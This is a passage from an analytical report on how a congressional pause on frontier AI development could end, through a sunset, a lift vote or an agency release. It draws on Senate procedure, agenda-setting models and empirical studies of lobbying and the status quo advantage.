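# Status quo advantage in lobbying and how an AI pause should end

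## How a pause can end and who then needs the votes

A pause on frontier AI is a legal halt to some part of the work of building the most capable AI models. Suppose Congress has enacted one. The companies under it will lobby to resume, and the people who campaigned for it will lobby to keep it in place. Which group has to win the next vote depends largely on the law's ending rule, the clause that sets how the pause ends.

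Lobbying is the attempt to influence government decisions, whether by meeting legislators, giving them information or organizing allies and voters. Researchers who study lobbying count everyone who wants the same outcome on an issue as one side, inside or outside government, whether or not they coordinate. The defender is the side that wants to keep existing policy, called the status quo, and the challenger is the side that wants to change it. The status quo usually survives. If that pattern held for AI, supporters of a pause could relax a little once it became law. Whether it holds depends on what happens under the law if nobody acts.

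### Sunset, lift vote and agency release

Under a sunset, the law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Under a lift vote, the law stays in force until the legislature votes to end it. A statute with no clause about ending works the same way. Under an agency release, the law stops applying when a regulator issues rules or makes a required finding, such as that developers can test new models reliably.

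Laws with expiry dates are common in the United States. They have the same force as other laws while they last, and the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that the two types differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. The First Congress debated this difference when it considered import duties. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without one, the president or a single chamber could block the repeal. James Madison also supported the expiry date, and Congress adopted it.

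Gerry's reply distinguishes two meanings of "status quo". One is the policy in force, which is the rule people live under today. The other is the legal default, which is what the law will be if nobody acts. Under a lift vote the two are the same, because AI companies must hold off today and must still hold off next year if Congress does nothing. Under a sunset they differ, because on the day before expiry the policy in force is a pause and the legal default is no pause. Supporters are then defending the existing rule, but they need to pass a bill to keep it, as challengers do to change a rule.

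The mobilization burden, the work of winning attention, allies and votes, falls on whoever loses if nothing happens. Under a sunset that is the pause's supporters, and under a lift vote it is the opponents. An agency release is harder to classify. The pause continues if neither Congress nor the regulator acts, as it would under a lift vote, but opponents can end it without a vote in Congress by persuading the regulator. Supporters would then need a new law to restore it.

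### What a bill has to get through

A bill to renew a pause and a bill to lift one face the same obstacles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can handle, and each committee's chair picks the ones that get formal attention. In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders then generally decide which bills reach the floor. Chairs or leaders who prefer what the law will do if no bill passes can often keep that outcome in place by not taking up the bill.

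Most contested bills run into trouble in the Senate, because no rule there lets a simple majority close debate on them. Senators who oppose a bill can filibuster it by threatening to keep debate going indefinitely. Ending a filibuster takes a vote called cloture, which needs three fifths of the Senate, normally 60 senators. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that opponents usually get at least two chances to filibuster, one on the motion to take up the bill and another on the bill itself. Cloture is also slow. Sixteen senators must sign a motion, the vote normally comes on the second day of session afterwards, and up to 30 more hours of consideration on the bill can follow. The Senate then takes its final vote, which needs only a simple majority. These delays hurt a pause's supporters if the pause has a fixed expiry date, and its opponents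 if ending the pause requires a vote to lift it.

Both chambers must pass the same text within the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to override the veto, and overrides are rare.

A bill's supporters have to win at every stage, so its opponents can stop it by winning at any one. With full attendance, 41 senators can stop most bills, as can a president backed by 34 senators or 146 of the 435 House members. Gersen writes that blocking a repeal is "almost certainly easier" than passing new legislation.

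### The same senators under two rules

Suppose 52 senators want the pause to continue and 48 want it to end. Every senator votes, nobody changes sides, the House will pass whichever bill comes up, and the president will sign it.

If 52 senators support the pause and 48 oppose it, neither side has the 60 votes needed for cloture. The pause therefore expires under a sunset, because supporters can't pass a renewal bill, but continues under a lift vote, because opponents can't pass a bill to end it.

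The ending rule decides the outcome whenever the pause has between 41 and 59 supporters in the Senate. Even if supporters were in the minority, 48 to 52, a sunset would still end the pause and requiring a vote to lift it would still keep it in place. With 60 or more supporters, the pause survives under both rules, and with 40 or fewer it ends under both.

A veto can raise the number of votes needed only for the side that has to pass a bill. If the president opposes the pause and it has a sunset, supporters need two thirds of both chambers to renew it. That is 67 senators, so they are fifteen votes short instead of eight. If the pause instead lasts until Congress votes to lift it, the same president does little for opponents, who still need 60 senators to get a bill to the White House. If the president favors the pause, opponents need 67 senators to lift it and are nineteen short, while supporters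 still need 60 to renew it.

| President's position | Senate supporters a pause needs to survive a sunset | Senate supporters a pause needs to survive a lift vote |
|---|---|---|
| Will sign either bill | 60 | 41 |
| Opposes the pause | 67 | 41 |
| Favors the pause | 60 | 34 |

These figures assume that all 100 senators vote and that the House also passes the bill, by two thirds where needed to override a veto. A House majority that opposes the pause can, on its own, block a bill to renew it and let the sunset take effect, and a majority that favors the pause can block a bill to lift it.

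The 52 supporters would be in a weaker position if an agency could end the pause than if lifting it required a vote in Congress. Once the agency had ended the pause, they would ordinarily need 60 votes to restore it, or 67 to override a veto. Their best chance comes earlier, because the Senate confirms the heads of many agencies and cloture on a nomination takes only a simple majority. They could reject a nominee who plans to end the pause, but they couldn't use a confirmation vote to stop an official already in the post.

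The 60-vote threshold is in dispute. In 2026 President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the legislative filibuster to pass a voter ID bill, and Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes senators putting their positions in writing under that pressure. Majority Leader John Thune was still resisting in late July, as Philip Elliott reported in *John Thune Isn’t Bowing to Trump’s Pressure* (2026). Democrats take over the Senate in 2027, according to Political Wire's *John Thune Vows to Maximize Lame Duck Push* (2026). They are weighing five ways to change the filibuster, but Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) argues that internal divisions and Trump's veto could keep even a sweeping change from mattering until 2029.

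If a simple majority could close debate, the pause in the example would survive under either rule, because the 52 supporters could renew it under a sunset and the 48 opponents could not lift it under a lift vote. If the president opposed the pause, the outcome would again depend on the rule. Renewal would need 67 senators and lifting would need 51, so the 52 supporters would lose under a sunset and win under a lift vote.

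### When the fight happens

The ending rule also affects when the two sides put in their effort. Gersen divides the political effort a law requires into enacting it and maintaining it, mostly by fighting off repeal and amendment. Opponents of a three-year law have little reason to attack it in its second year, since blocking the renewal a year later will be easier. A ten-year law expires so far in the future that in the early years its opponents should treat it as permanent and push for repeal.

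A sunset also doesn't protect a law from early repeal. Congress passed a federal bankruptcy law in 1800 with a five-year term and repealed it after three. Opponents of a pause with a sunset can therefore try to find 60 votes to repeal it at any time and, if they fail, wait for it to expire.

Supporters might accept such a clause partly because temporary laws are probably easier to pass. Legislators who would not vote for an open-ended halt may vote for a two-year one. Supporters then get their pause sooner but take on a second campaign later. There is also a democratic case for such a clause, which Alexander Hamilton made when defending the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that the limit would force legislators to reconsider the army and vote on it in front of their constituents, and would give the opposition a regular occasion to rouse the public.

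Expiry dates do not always lead to a fight over renewal. American states passed many sunset laws for agencies and regulations in the 1970s, and *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* concludes that legislators rubber-stamped most extensions. This is probably only slight comfort to supporters of a pause with a sunset. Renewal is easy when nobody organizes against it, but a halt to frontier AI development would have rich and attentive opponents when it was due to expire.

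### How the fallback shapes what can pass

In the 52 to 48 example, every vote is all or nothing. In practice, legislators can also pass a weaker or stricter pause, and the legal default affects which of these they will accept. The standard model comes from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In the model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law. Romer and Rosenthal call this fallback the "status quo", even where it is far from last year's spending, and it corresponds to what this report calls the legal default.

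Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and minds overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is $8 million, that voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fallback is $4 million, the limit rises to $16 million, and if it is zero, to $20 million. If *m* is the voter's preferred budget and *q* is a fallback below it, the superintendent can get as much as 2*m* − *q*. Once the fallback reaches $10 million, no larger budget can pass. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally, without assuming this symmetry, that lowering a fallback already below the median voter's preference never lowers the budget that passes, as long as each voter has one preferred level and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction.

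Romer and Rosenthal suspected that sunset legislation, which Congress was then considering for federal programs, could increase spending on programs that most legislators would not let die, because the threat of a zero budget would strengthen the agency asking for money. The legislation's backers hoped that forcing programs to expire would trim spending.

In the model, the outcome for an AI pause depends on how senators in the middle feel about the fallback. Under a sunset, the fallback is no pause. If that frightens these senators, supporters can get their votes for a renewal stricter than the senators would have chosen, but if they find it tolerable, supporters must weaken the renewal until it appeals to them. Under a lift vote, the fallback is the pause as enacted, so opponents must offer something, such as an exemption for smaller training runs. The more the senators in the middle dislike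 the existing pause, the larger the exemption opponents can win. A very strict pause with a lift vote is therefore hard to abolish but may be easier to loosen than a mild one.

The model allows only one proposer and one vote, with no bargaining between voters. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that legislatures offer more room for trades and rival proposals. A committee chair who is happy to see a pause expire can also propose nothing, which the superintendent, who wants a bigger budget, would never want to do.

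Must-pass bills are the main way around the ordinary hurdles because hardly any legislator wants them to fail. Existing law continues when Congress fails to pass an ordinary bill, but when it fails to fund the government, funding drops to zero and agencies shut, as Ryan and Minkoff explain in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process*. Senators who would filibuster a clause on its own may therefore let it through inside a spending bill. The practice is well established, and one such bill in 1998 carried 27 policy provisions, on subjects from children's online privacy to fisheries. Ryan and Minkoff also find that spending laws grow longer as the actors who can block a bill move further apart, but they find no similar effect for other laws.

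Either side could use this route, supporters to renew a pause and opponents to lift one. It fails when the other side would rather accept a shutdown than the clause. In 2013 the House attached provisions to defund and delay the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The Senate refused, the government shut down, and the House eventually dropped the provisions. A sunset on an AI pause does not by itself create the pressure of a spending deadline, because in a Senate split 52 to 48 nearly half the members would be content to let the pause expire. To create that pressure, supporters would have to get the renewal into the spending bill and convince opponents that supporters would shut down the government rather than remove it.

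## The study of 98 lobbying issues in Washington

Much of the evidence that existing policy tends to survive lobbying comes from a study of 98 issues in Washington by five political scientists. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) describe it in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which the University of Chicago Press published in 2009. They interviewed lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, then followed each issue for about four years to see who got what they wanted. Defenders of existing policy usually won, and money predicted the result poorly. How much this finding would help an AI pause depends partly on what the team counted as existing policy.

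### Choosing the issues

Earlier research had focused on famous fights and on bills that reached a vote, but most lobbying involves neither. There is no list of everything lobbyists work on, so the team built a sample in two steps. Federal law requires organizations that lobby above a minimum level to file reports naming their issues. In the 1996 reports, 5,907 organizations named a total of 49,518 issues. The team first drew organizations at random from these reports, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the number of issues it had named. They then asked a staff lobbyist at each selected organization to describe the federal issue they had worked on most recently, even if another was more interesting.

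The two steps offset each other. An organization with 100 issues was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as an organization with one, but each of its issues had only a one-in-100 chance of being its latest. An issue's chance of selection therefore depended on how many organizations were working on it.

The 98 issues range from health insurance reform to the trade in bear organs. Most were obscure. More than 70 percent got no television news coverage, and only 51 reached a floor vote in either chamber. Interest groups ran television advertisements on just four. A fight over an AI pause would be far more visible than the typical issue in the study.

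Of the 173 lobbyists the team approached, 98 (57 percent) took part. Some of the others did not want to discuss a pending issue. Because staff lobbyists mostly deal with Congress, the sample probably also has too few issues that courts or agencies settle on their own. It is therefore better evidence about pauses that end through a sunset clause or a vote to lift them than about pauses that an agency ends.

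Each lobbyist also named the other people and organizations involved, and the team interviewed many of them, bringing the total to 315 interviews. The team identified 2,221 important advocates and grouped them into 214 sides by the outcome each wanted. They interviewed someone from 171 of those sides. Usually, one side sought a change and another defended the existing policy. About 41 percent of the advocates were government officials, mostly members of Congress.

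### What counted as winning

The team recorded each outcome twice, at the end of the two-year Congress in which they first heard about the issue and at the end of the next one. They called a change significant if it was likely to have a large effect on the people it covered. When a significant change occurred, its advocates tended to get most or all of what they wanted. When the change was modest, they got a small part. For example, some health professionals wanted standard insurance to cover hearing tests for newborns, and Congress gave them 22 state grants of about $150,000 each.

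Each side then scored 2 if it fully achieved its goal, 1 if it partly did and 0 if it failed. The defenders' goal was no change.

The team classified each side as defending or challenging the status quo. For legislative issues, the status quo was the policy in place before the start of the session of Congress in which the team identified the issue. For regulatory issues, it was the policy in place at the start of the calendar year in which the team identified the issue. About 40 percent of sides defended the status quo and 60 percent challenged it.

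### How often policy changed

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy stayed the same on most issues, but 27 of the 40 changes after four years were significant. These included all ten issues on which policy first changed in the third or fourth year.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this pattern to the shortage of attention in Washington. Congressional leaders will not reopen a policy until advocates convince them that something is seriously wrong with it, and by then small repairs look inadequate. Advocates also watch one another, and when a campaign seems likely to succeed, others join it and some opponents stop fighting it in exchange for a say in the new policy. For a pause with a lift vote, this suggests that outright repeal is a bigger danger than gradual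 loosening. Romer and Rosenthal's bargaining model implied the opposite, because in it opponents won exemptions from senators in the middle.

A commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, calls 40 percent "an astonishing success rate" for people trying to change policy, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. That is a reasonable reading. The sample contains only issues that somebody was lobbying on, and lobbyists prefer issues with some chance of success. Policies that nobody is lobbying against must survive more often than these did. An AI pause would face opposing lobbyists from its first day, so the survival rate of 58 in 98 is the more relevant figure, but it covers only four years. It would be less reassuring to supporters who want a pause to last ten, especially as lobbying campaigns tend to be long. On 62 of the 98 issues, advocates were active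 before the study began and still active after the first Congress it covered had ended.

Prominent issues may also be less stable. Of the seven that drew the most attention from Congress and the press, four saw significant change within four years and three saw none. Seven is too few to generalize from, and the team found only a weak link between attention and change across the whole sample.

### Comparing the richer and poorer sides

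Business groups had far more money than citizen groups, their usual critics. Companies reported spending an average of about $1.05 million on lobbying and trade associations about $1.26 million, compared with $178,000 for citizen groups. Companies were also more than twice as likely as citizen groups to have allies in the White House or the party leadership.

These advantages had little relationship to success. The team calculated correlations between resources and success, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For individual organizations, they compared six resources with four measures of success, and every correlation fell between −0.04 and 0.08. When they added up the resources of everyone on a side, the correlations for money rose to at most 0.13, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The only resource that helped with any consistency was support from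 mid-level officials, such as committee chairs and senior agency staff, which had significant correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 with three of the four measures.

The simplest comparison sets rival sides on the same issue against each other and asks how often the better-equipped one got its way.

| Resource | Issues compared | Issues won by the side with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level government allies | 55 | 56% |
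| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Finances of associations | 64 | 55% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Finances of businesses | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| High-level government allies | 31 | 45% |

None of these figures is statistically different from a coin toss. The team argues that if money bought influence, the split should be 80 to 20, or at least 60 to 40. Their data rule out 80 to 20 but not 60 to 40, because with 64 issues the margin of error on the 52 percent for lobbying spending is about 12 points in either direction.

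Another reason to expect weak correlations is that lobbying reports give an organization's total spending, not its spending on each issue. A company with a huge budget may have spent almost nothing on the issue in the sample, and errors of this kind make a real relationship look smaller than it is.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) raises a different objection, that a small top tier of entrenched groups generally does get its way and a sample full of other organizations hides this. The book contains a partial answer. Its team had checked *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organizations, at least one of which was active on 52 of the 98 issues. Having more of them on a side did not help, with correlations of −0.03 after two years and −0.02 after four. On 17 issues, organizations on the list opposed one another.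 But *Fortune* ranked groups by reputation, and its list included unions and citizen groups as well as business lobbies. A narrower set of powerful organizations that agreed with each other might do better.

### What the models add

According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Money plays a noticeable role in the team's fuller statistical models, more than that figure suggests.

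These models estimate how each factor affects a side's chance of success when the others stay the same. The team combined ten measures, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions and number of members, into one index. They subtracted the opponents' total from each side's own, so the models compare a side with its opponents instead of with lobbyists in general. They ran separate models for 63 defending sides and 107 challenging sides.

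| Situation | Chance that a defender keeps existing policy for two years | Chance that a challenger wins some change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Few resources relative to rivals (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Many resources relative to rivals (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
| Administration not on the other side | 88% | 24% |
| Administration on the other side | 29% | 6% |

A defender with few resources had a 76 percent chance of winning, compared with 32 percent for a challenger with many. This is the strongest evidence in the book that defending existing policy is an advantage. Resources still helped both sides. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources cut a defender's risk of losing from 24 percent to 6 percent and nearly doubled a challenger's chance of winning.

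The effect of resources faded with time. The models are ordered logits, so the coefficients describe changes in the odds of a better outcome. For defenders, the two-year coefficient on relative resources is 1.24, which means one extra point on the index multiplies the odds by about 3.5. After four years the coefficient falls to 0.64, which multiplies the odds by 1.9 and is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. For challengers it drops from 0.72 to 0.06, which is nearly zero. If this carried over to AI, a well-funded campaign against a pause would get most of its benefit from money early on.

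The president's administration mattered more than any other factor in the models. Over two years, the coefficient for facing the administration is −3.10 for defenders of existing policy and −2.00 for challengers. Both shrink by about half after four years. In the raw counts, significant policy change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration wanted change, but on only one of the 18 where it defended existing policy. Some of this may be selection, because presidents can choose fights they expect to win.

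Mid-level government allies helped defenders slightly and made almost no difference to challengers. Opposition from members of Congress or from organized interests had no measurable effect on either side. The models leave a lot unexplained, especially for challengers. The pseudo R², a rough measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.29 for defenders and 0.11 for challengers after two years. After four years, it is 0.16 for defenders and 0.04 for challengers.

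The book's results suggest that a president who opposed a pause with a lift vote could do more against it than the vote counts in the previous section implied. Opponents would still need 60 senators, but a president can put a neglected issue on the agenda, win over undecided legislators and use executive powers. When Congress dropped a provision to make generic AIDS drugs available in Africa, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

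### When one side was much richer

Only 19 issues had a large mismatch, with one side leading by at least one standard deviation on the resource index. Challengers led on 12 of these and won a policy change on five. Defenders led on the other seven and kept the existing policy on six.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are this unbalanced, but the results for challengers don't really support this. The richest challengers succeeded on five of 12 issues, or 42 percent, while policy changed on 41 percent of all issues in the sample. The richest defenders did better than average, but even if money made no difference, they would have about a one-in-seven chance of keeping existing policy on at least six of seven issues.

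Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed labor unions. When it stood alone against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, it won nine of 16 issues and the coalitions won the other seven. On most issues, companies or trade associations were active on both sides.

The second comparison is more encouraging for supporters of a pause, and it suggests that citizen groups should look for allies with members in the affected professions. But the totals are small, and they combine issues where business defended existing policy with issues where business opposed it.

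### Why money seems not to matter

Large campaigns tend to provoke large opposing campaigns. The resources of opposing sides had a correlation of 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 where it changed. Organizations save their effort for fights that look winnable or dangerous, so when one side spends heavily, the other is often spending too. When the two sides are evenly matched, money can be essential to both without predicting which one wins.

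Rich and poor groups also often work together. The team compared each organization's resources with those of its allies and found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.31. In one case, telephone companies paid for an entire campaign to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to represent it in public, though the effort failed. In the dispute over AIDS drugs for Africa, the activist group ACT UP had no lobbyists and said it had no paid staff, while the drug industry's trade association was one of the best-funded lobbies in the country. But ACT UP had many allies and the association had few, so the two sides were much closer in resources than the two organizations were.

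Everyone on a side gets the same result, so when a poor group wins alongside a rich one, the correlation between an organization's wealth and its success falls. This helps explain why the correlations for individual organizations are tiny. It is less relevant to the comparisons between whole sides, which already add up everyone's resources.

The explanation that matters most for a pause is that existing policy already reflects past power. The book's example is student loans. Banks made the loans, the government guaranteed them, and students paid more than they would have by borrowing directly from the government. Banks had won those terms in earlier rounds of lobbying, so there was no particular reason to expect the next change to favor them again. The book compares this to a share price. If the price already includes what investors know about a company, it could move in either direction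 next. Similarly, wealth could have a large effect on what policy looks like and almost none on how it changes from year to year.

### Why a new pause would be different

This argument assumes that the people a policy affects have had time to push it toward what they want, which would not be true of a new pause. Congress might pass one after a frightening accident, when public concern was unusually high and companies were on the defensive. A year later the concern might have faded, while the companies would still have money, lobbyists and a strong reason to use them against the pause. In the share-price comparison, a new pause would be like a price that had jumped on one day's news, and investors would have some reason to expect it to fall.

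The team expects one-sided fights to be rare because a policy that badly hurt many powerful interests would have had trouble passing. A pause would be such a policy, at least from the industry's point of view. The team also argues that policy should respond to changes in how much each side mobilizes. Supporters would therefore have to keep up much of the effort that won the pause, even if the law had no expiry date.

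Some of the 98 issues involved policies that were new at the time, and several did not last:

- The Clinton administration issued broad rules on physically demanding work after the November 2000 election. Congress revoked them soon after President Bush took office, before they had taken effect.
- In 1997 the Interior Department limited the land that mines could use for processing ore. Mining companies failed to overturn the policy in Congress and won only an exemption for one mine in Washington State. President Bush's appointees then rescinded it.
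- A policy on building roads in national forests changed under one president, and the next partly reversed it.

Two others stayed in place. A law requiring safer needles in hospitals passed both chambers without an opposing vote, and nobody tried to repeal it. New limits on sulfur in gasoline survived although they required a 90 percent reduction and small refineries expected bankruptcies. Car makers and environmentalists supported those limits, and the Bush administration later extended them to diesel.

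All three reversed policies had come from the executive branch, and they were reversed after a new president took office. A pause written into law would be harder to undo than any of them. The two policies that survived had either almost no opposition or the support of a major industry, and a pause might have neither. Five cases picked out of 98 can't establish a rule, but they suggest that being in force does little to protect a new policy.

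The mining case also shows a risk in letting an agency lift a pause. The industry had the Senate's support but could not get a bill through the House. It got what it wanted as soon as friendlier officials ran the department.

### Existing policy with an expiry date

The book's appendix has no separate rule for expiring laws. A pause with a sunset would normally have taken effect before the session in which Congress debated renewing it, so the team's definition would count the pause's supporters as defenders of the status quo. The study therefore treats the policy in force as the status quo, rather than what would happen if Congress did nothing.

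One of the 98 issues was whether Congress should renew a tax credit for wind energy. Twenty-two of the important advocates supported renewal and one opposed it. Under the team's definition, the 22 were defending existing policy, even though the credit would end if Congress did nothing.

The definition probably had little effect on the overall results, because Baumgartner and colleagues found that renewals were a relatively small part of what lobbyists worked on. On most of the issues, existing policy would have continued if nobody acted. The high success rates for defenders are therefore reasonable evidence about a pause that continues until a vote lifts it, but they don't apply directly to a pause that its supporters have to renew.

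A sunset would divide the advantages that the book attributes to existing policy between the pause's supporters and its opponents. Some come from the policy already being in force. Defenders can warn that a change might cost too much or have unexpected effects. Committee chairs often helped write the policy and are reluctant to admit that it has failed. Experts in the field share an understanding of why it exists and quickly point out what a new proposal leaves out. The pause's supporters could still use all of these advantages in a renewal fight, although a pause only a few years old might not have much expert support yet.

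The side that doesn't need to pass a bill has other advantages. More than 40 percent of the sides in the study had trouble getting anyone to pay attention to their issue. Many also struggled to find champions in both parties, often because one party had other priorities rather than because it objected. Under an AI pause, these problems would fall on whichever side had to pass a bill. Opponents of a pause might also disagree about what should replace it. On 22 of the 98 issues, separate sides wanted different changes and worked against each other, while defenders of the status quo almost always formed a single side.

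Fixed dates also affected when people lobbied. Advocacy was almost continuous on most issues. Exceptions included the farm bill and an aviation fund, which Congress revisited at regular intervals. This fits Gersen's expectation that opponents of a short-lived law will wait for it to come up for renewal.

### Ending China's yearly renewals

One of the most prominent fights in the sample was over China's trade status. Before 2000, the president renewed China's normal access to the American market each year, and under the Trade Act of 1974 the renewal stood unless Congress voted to block it. American businesses wanted to end the yearly renewals, and President Clinton proposed making the status permanent.

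The team counted 16 important participants in favor and 15 against. The opponents included the House Democratic whips, who organize the party's votes and who gave members lists of colleagues to persuade. The supporters included the White House, three former presidents, many businesses and most Republicans in both chambers. Many lobbyists worked on nothing else for months. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, later credited its success to an aggressive early start and local education efforts. The House considered no amendments, and hardly anyone proposed settling for another one-year extension. Congress made the status permanent, which the team recorded as a significant change.

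Congress changed how the trade policy could end but left American tariffs on Chinese goods the same. Businesses already had the policy they wanted, and the yearly renewal favored them because their critics had to pass a measure to stop it. They still ran a huge campaign to remove the annual risk of losing, partly because companies planning to invest in China needed to know that the policy would last.

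Under the team's definition, these businesses were challengers, because the yearly renewals were the existing policy. Supporters of an AI pause with a sunset would be in the same position if they later tried to make it permanent. They would be asking Congress for a major change, even though the pause would stay the same. The businesses succeeded on China with the support of the president and most of the majority party. Supporters of a pause would have to build a similar coalition before it expired, against an industry with strong reasons to let it expire.

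## Later tests on American and European proposals

The 98-issue study covered one city over a few years. Researchers have asked similar questions about other sets of proposals in Washington and the European Union. In most of these studies, money only weakly predicts success. Existing policy often survives in the American samples but does so much less often in the European one. The reason for that difference is directly relevant to how an AI pause should end.

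### Money and success among 776 lobbyists

John Heinz and three colleagues interviewed 776 lobbyists in Washington in 1983 and 1984, the largest set of interviews with American lobbyists. They asked each one about up to five proposals, chosen from those on agriculture, energy, health and labor that had made the news between 1977 and 1982. McKay and Webb (2018) explain in *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity* that this method favored prominent issues and prominent lobbyists. The interviews are old, but they complement the 98 issues, most of which were obscure.

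For *Buying Policy?* (2012), the political scientist Amy McKay combined the interviews with data on each employer's resources. She measured success in three ways: the lobbyist's own rating, the average rating among everyone pursuing the same goal, and whether the proposal became law. *For lobbyists, money doesn’t buy policy* (2013) reports that an employer's income, membership and campaign contributions did not predict success. Business lobbyists won no more often than public interest lobbyists, although they thought they won more.

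Money may help indirectly. Lobbyists did better if they had been in the job longer, had former colleagues in Congress or the White House, or worked in more venues (Congress, agencies, the courts and public opinion). Richer employers were more likely to have these advantages. McKay reasonably considers this a long way from buying policy, but an AI company that can afford to fight a pause in Congress and in court at the same time still benefits from its wealth.

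Lawyers and contract lobbyists, who work for several clients, were more often on the losing side. McKay suspects that clients hire them when success looks difficult. If so, some of the money in these samples went to fights that were already going badly, which would make spending look less useful than it was.

### Lobbying against a proposal

McKay's other 2012 paper, *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes*, found that lobbying against a proposal has more effect than lobbying for one. Matt Lerner's *Informational Lobbying* (2020), a review of research on lobbying Congress, found the same pattern in two other studies. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2018) studied bills to suspend tariffs. Members of Congress introduced about 1,400 of these bills between 1999 and 2006, and money spent opposing a suspension had a larger effect than money spent supporting one. Caldeira and Wright (1998) studied Supreme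 Court nominations and estimated that two fewer senators would have opposed Robert Bork, whom the Senate rejected in 1987, if the lobbying against him had been 10 percent smaller.

A *Nature Climate Change* study of the 2009 climate bill also supports a status quo advantage. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, lobbying was significantly more effective when done by firms that expected the bill to cost them money. AI companies would be opposing a bill to renew the pause under a sunset, while the pause's supporters would be opposing a bill to end it under a lift vote.

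Lerner is 70 percent confident that a dollar spent against a proposal has more effect than a dollar spent for it. That seems about right, because McKay and Webb found only faint signs that the number of lobbyists on either side mattered in the 77 proposals from the Heinz interviews. Proposals with more lobbyists in favor were slightly more likely to be adopted, and those with more against were slightly less likely, but neither relationship was statistically significant. With so few proposals, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

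The president's position mattered far more. In their main model, a proposal had an 81 percent chance of adoption if the president supported it, 50 percent if the president took no position and 18 percent if the president opposed it. The administration's position was also the strongest factor in the 98-issue study.

Even odds of change without the president's help is a high rate compared with the 98-issue sample, in which 40 policies changed within four years. The Heinz team took its proposals from news coverage, so many had probably already attracted serious attention in Congress. A bill to lift or renew an AI pause would attract attention too, and existing policy on such issues may be less likely to survive than the 98-issue average suggests.

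### Why Gilens and Page found more influence

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page found that business groups and affluent people have substantial influence over federal policy and that average citizens have almost none. This seems to contradict the 98-issue study. They took 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favored a specific policy change, and checked whether each change happened within four years.

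To measure lobbying, they recorded the positions of organizations on *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies and of ten industries that spent heavily. A group with a strong position counted as one and a group with a mild position as half. If *F* is the total in favor and *A* the total against, the score is

ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*A* + 1)

The logarithms reflect an assumption that each additional ally adds less than the one before. With five groups strongly against a change and none for it, the score is −1.79 and the estimated chance of adoption is 16 percent. With five strongly for it and none against, the score is +1.79 and the estimated chance is 47 percent. Both estimates assume that average and affluent citizens are evenly split.

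This result conflicts less with the 98-issue study than it appears to. Taken alone, the group score explains 2.8 percent of the variation in outcomes, a correlation of about 0.17. The highest correlation between a side's money and its success in the 98-issue study was 0.13. With 214 sides, a correlation must reach roughly 0.13 to be distinguishable from zero, and more if sides on the same issue affect each other's results. A weak relationship could therefore exist in both samples but be detectable only in the larger one. Gilens and Page read the 98-issue models as showing a modest advantage for the side with more resources.

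The two studies also measured different things. Gilens and Page counted the groups that took a position, not what they spent, and a score of five to none describes a one-sided fight, whereas on the 98 issues, big campaigns usually met big opposing campaigns. The Sunlight Foundation suggests that the largest lobbies are strong enough to deter opponents, which a comparison of active rivals would miss. Of the 100 businesses that spent the most on lobbying, 91 percent stayed in the top 100 from 2011 to 2012, up from 76 percent from 1998 to 1999.

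Business groups together had nearly twice the estimated effect of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them were active on a typical issue. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group. Supporters of a pause might therefore gain more from recruiting well-known organizations than from matching the industry's budget.

Existing policy had a large advantage in this sample. When 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened 43 percent of the time. Even with strong support from both affluent people and interest groups, only 56 percent of changes went through. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one powerful group took a position, 55 percent were opposed by most of the groups involved and 36 percent were favored by most of them.

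Suppose five powerful groups wanted an AI pause to end and none wanted it to continue. If a bill to lift the pause fared like the average proposal with that lineup, it would pass within four years 47 percent of the time, so the pause would survive 53 percent of the time. A bill to renew the pause would face the same groups as opponents and pass 16 percent of the time. The 16 percent figure is probably too low, because supporters of a renewal can point to a policy that is already working, and most of the changes in the sample were to policies that would otherwise have continued. Still, these differences would have to matter a lot to close the gap.

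### Following money to particular policies

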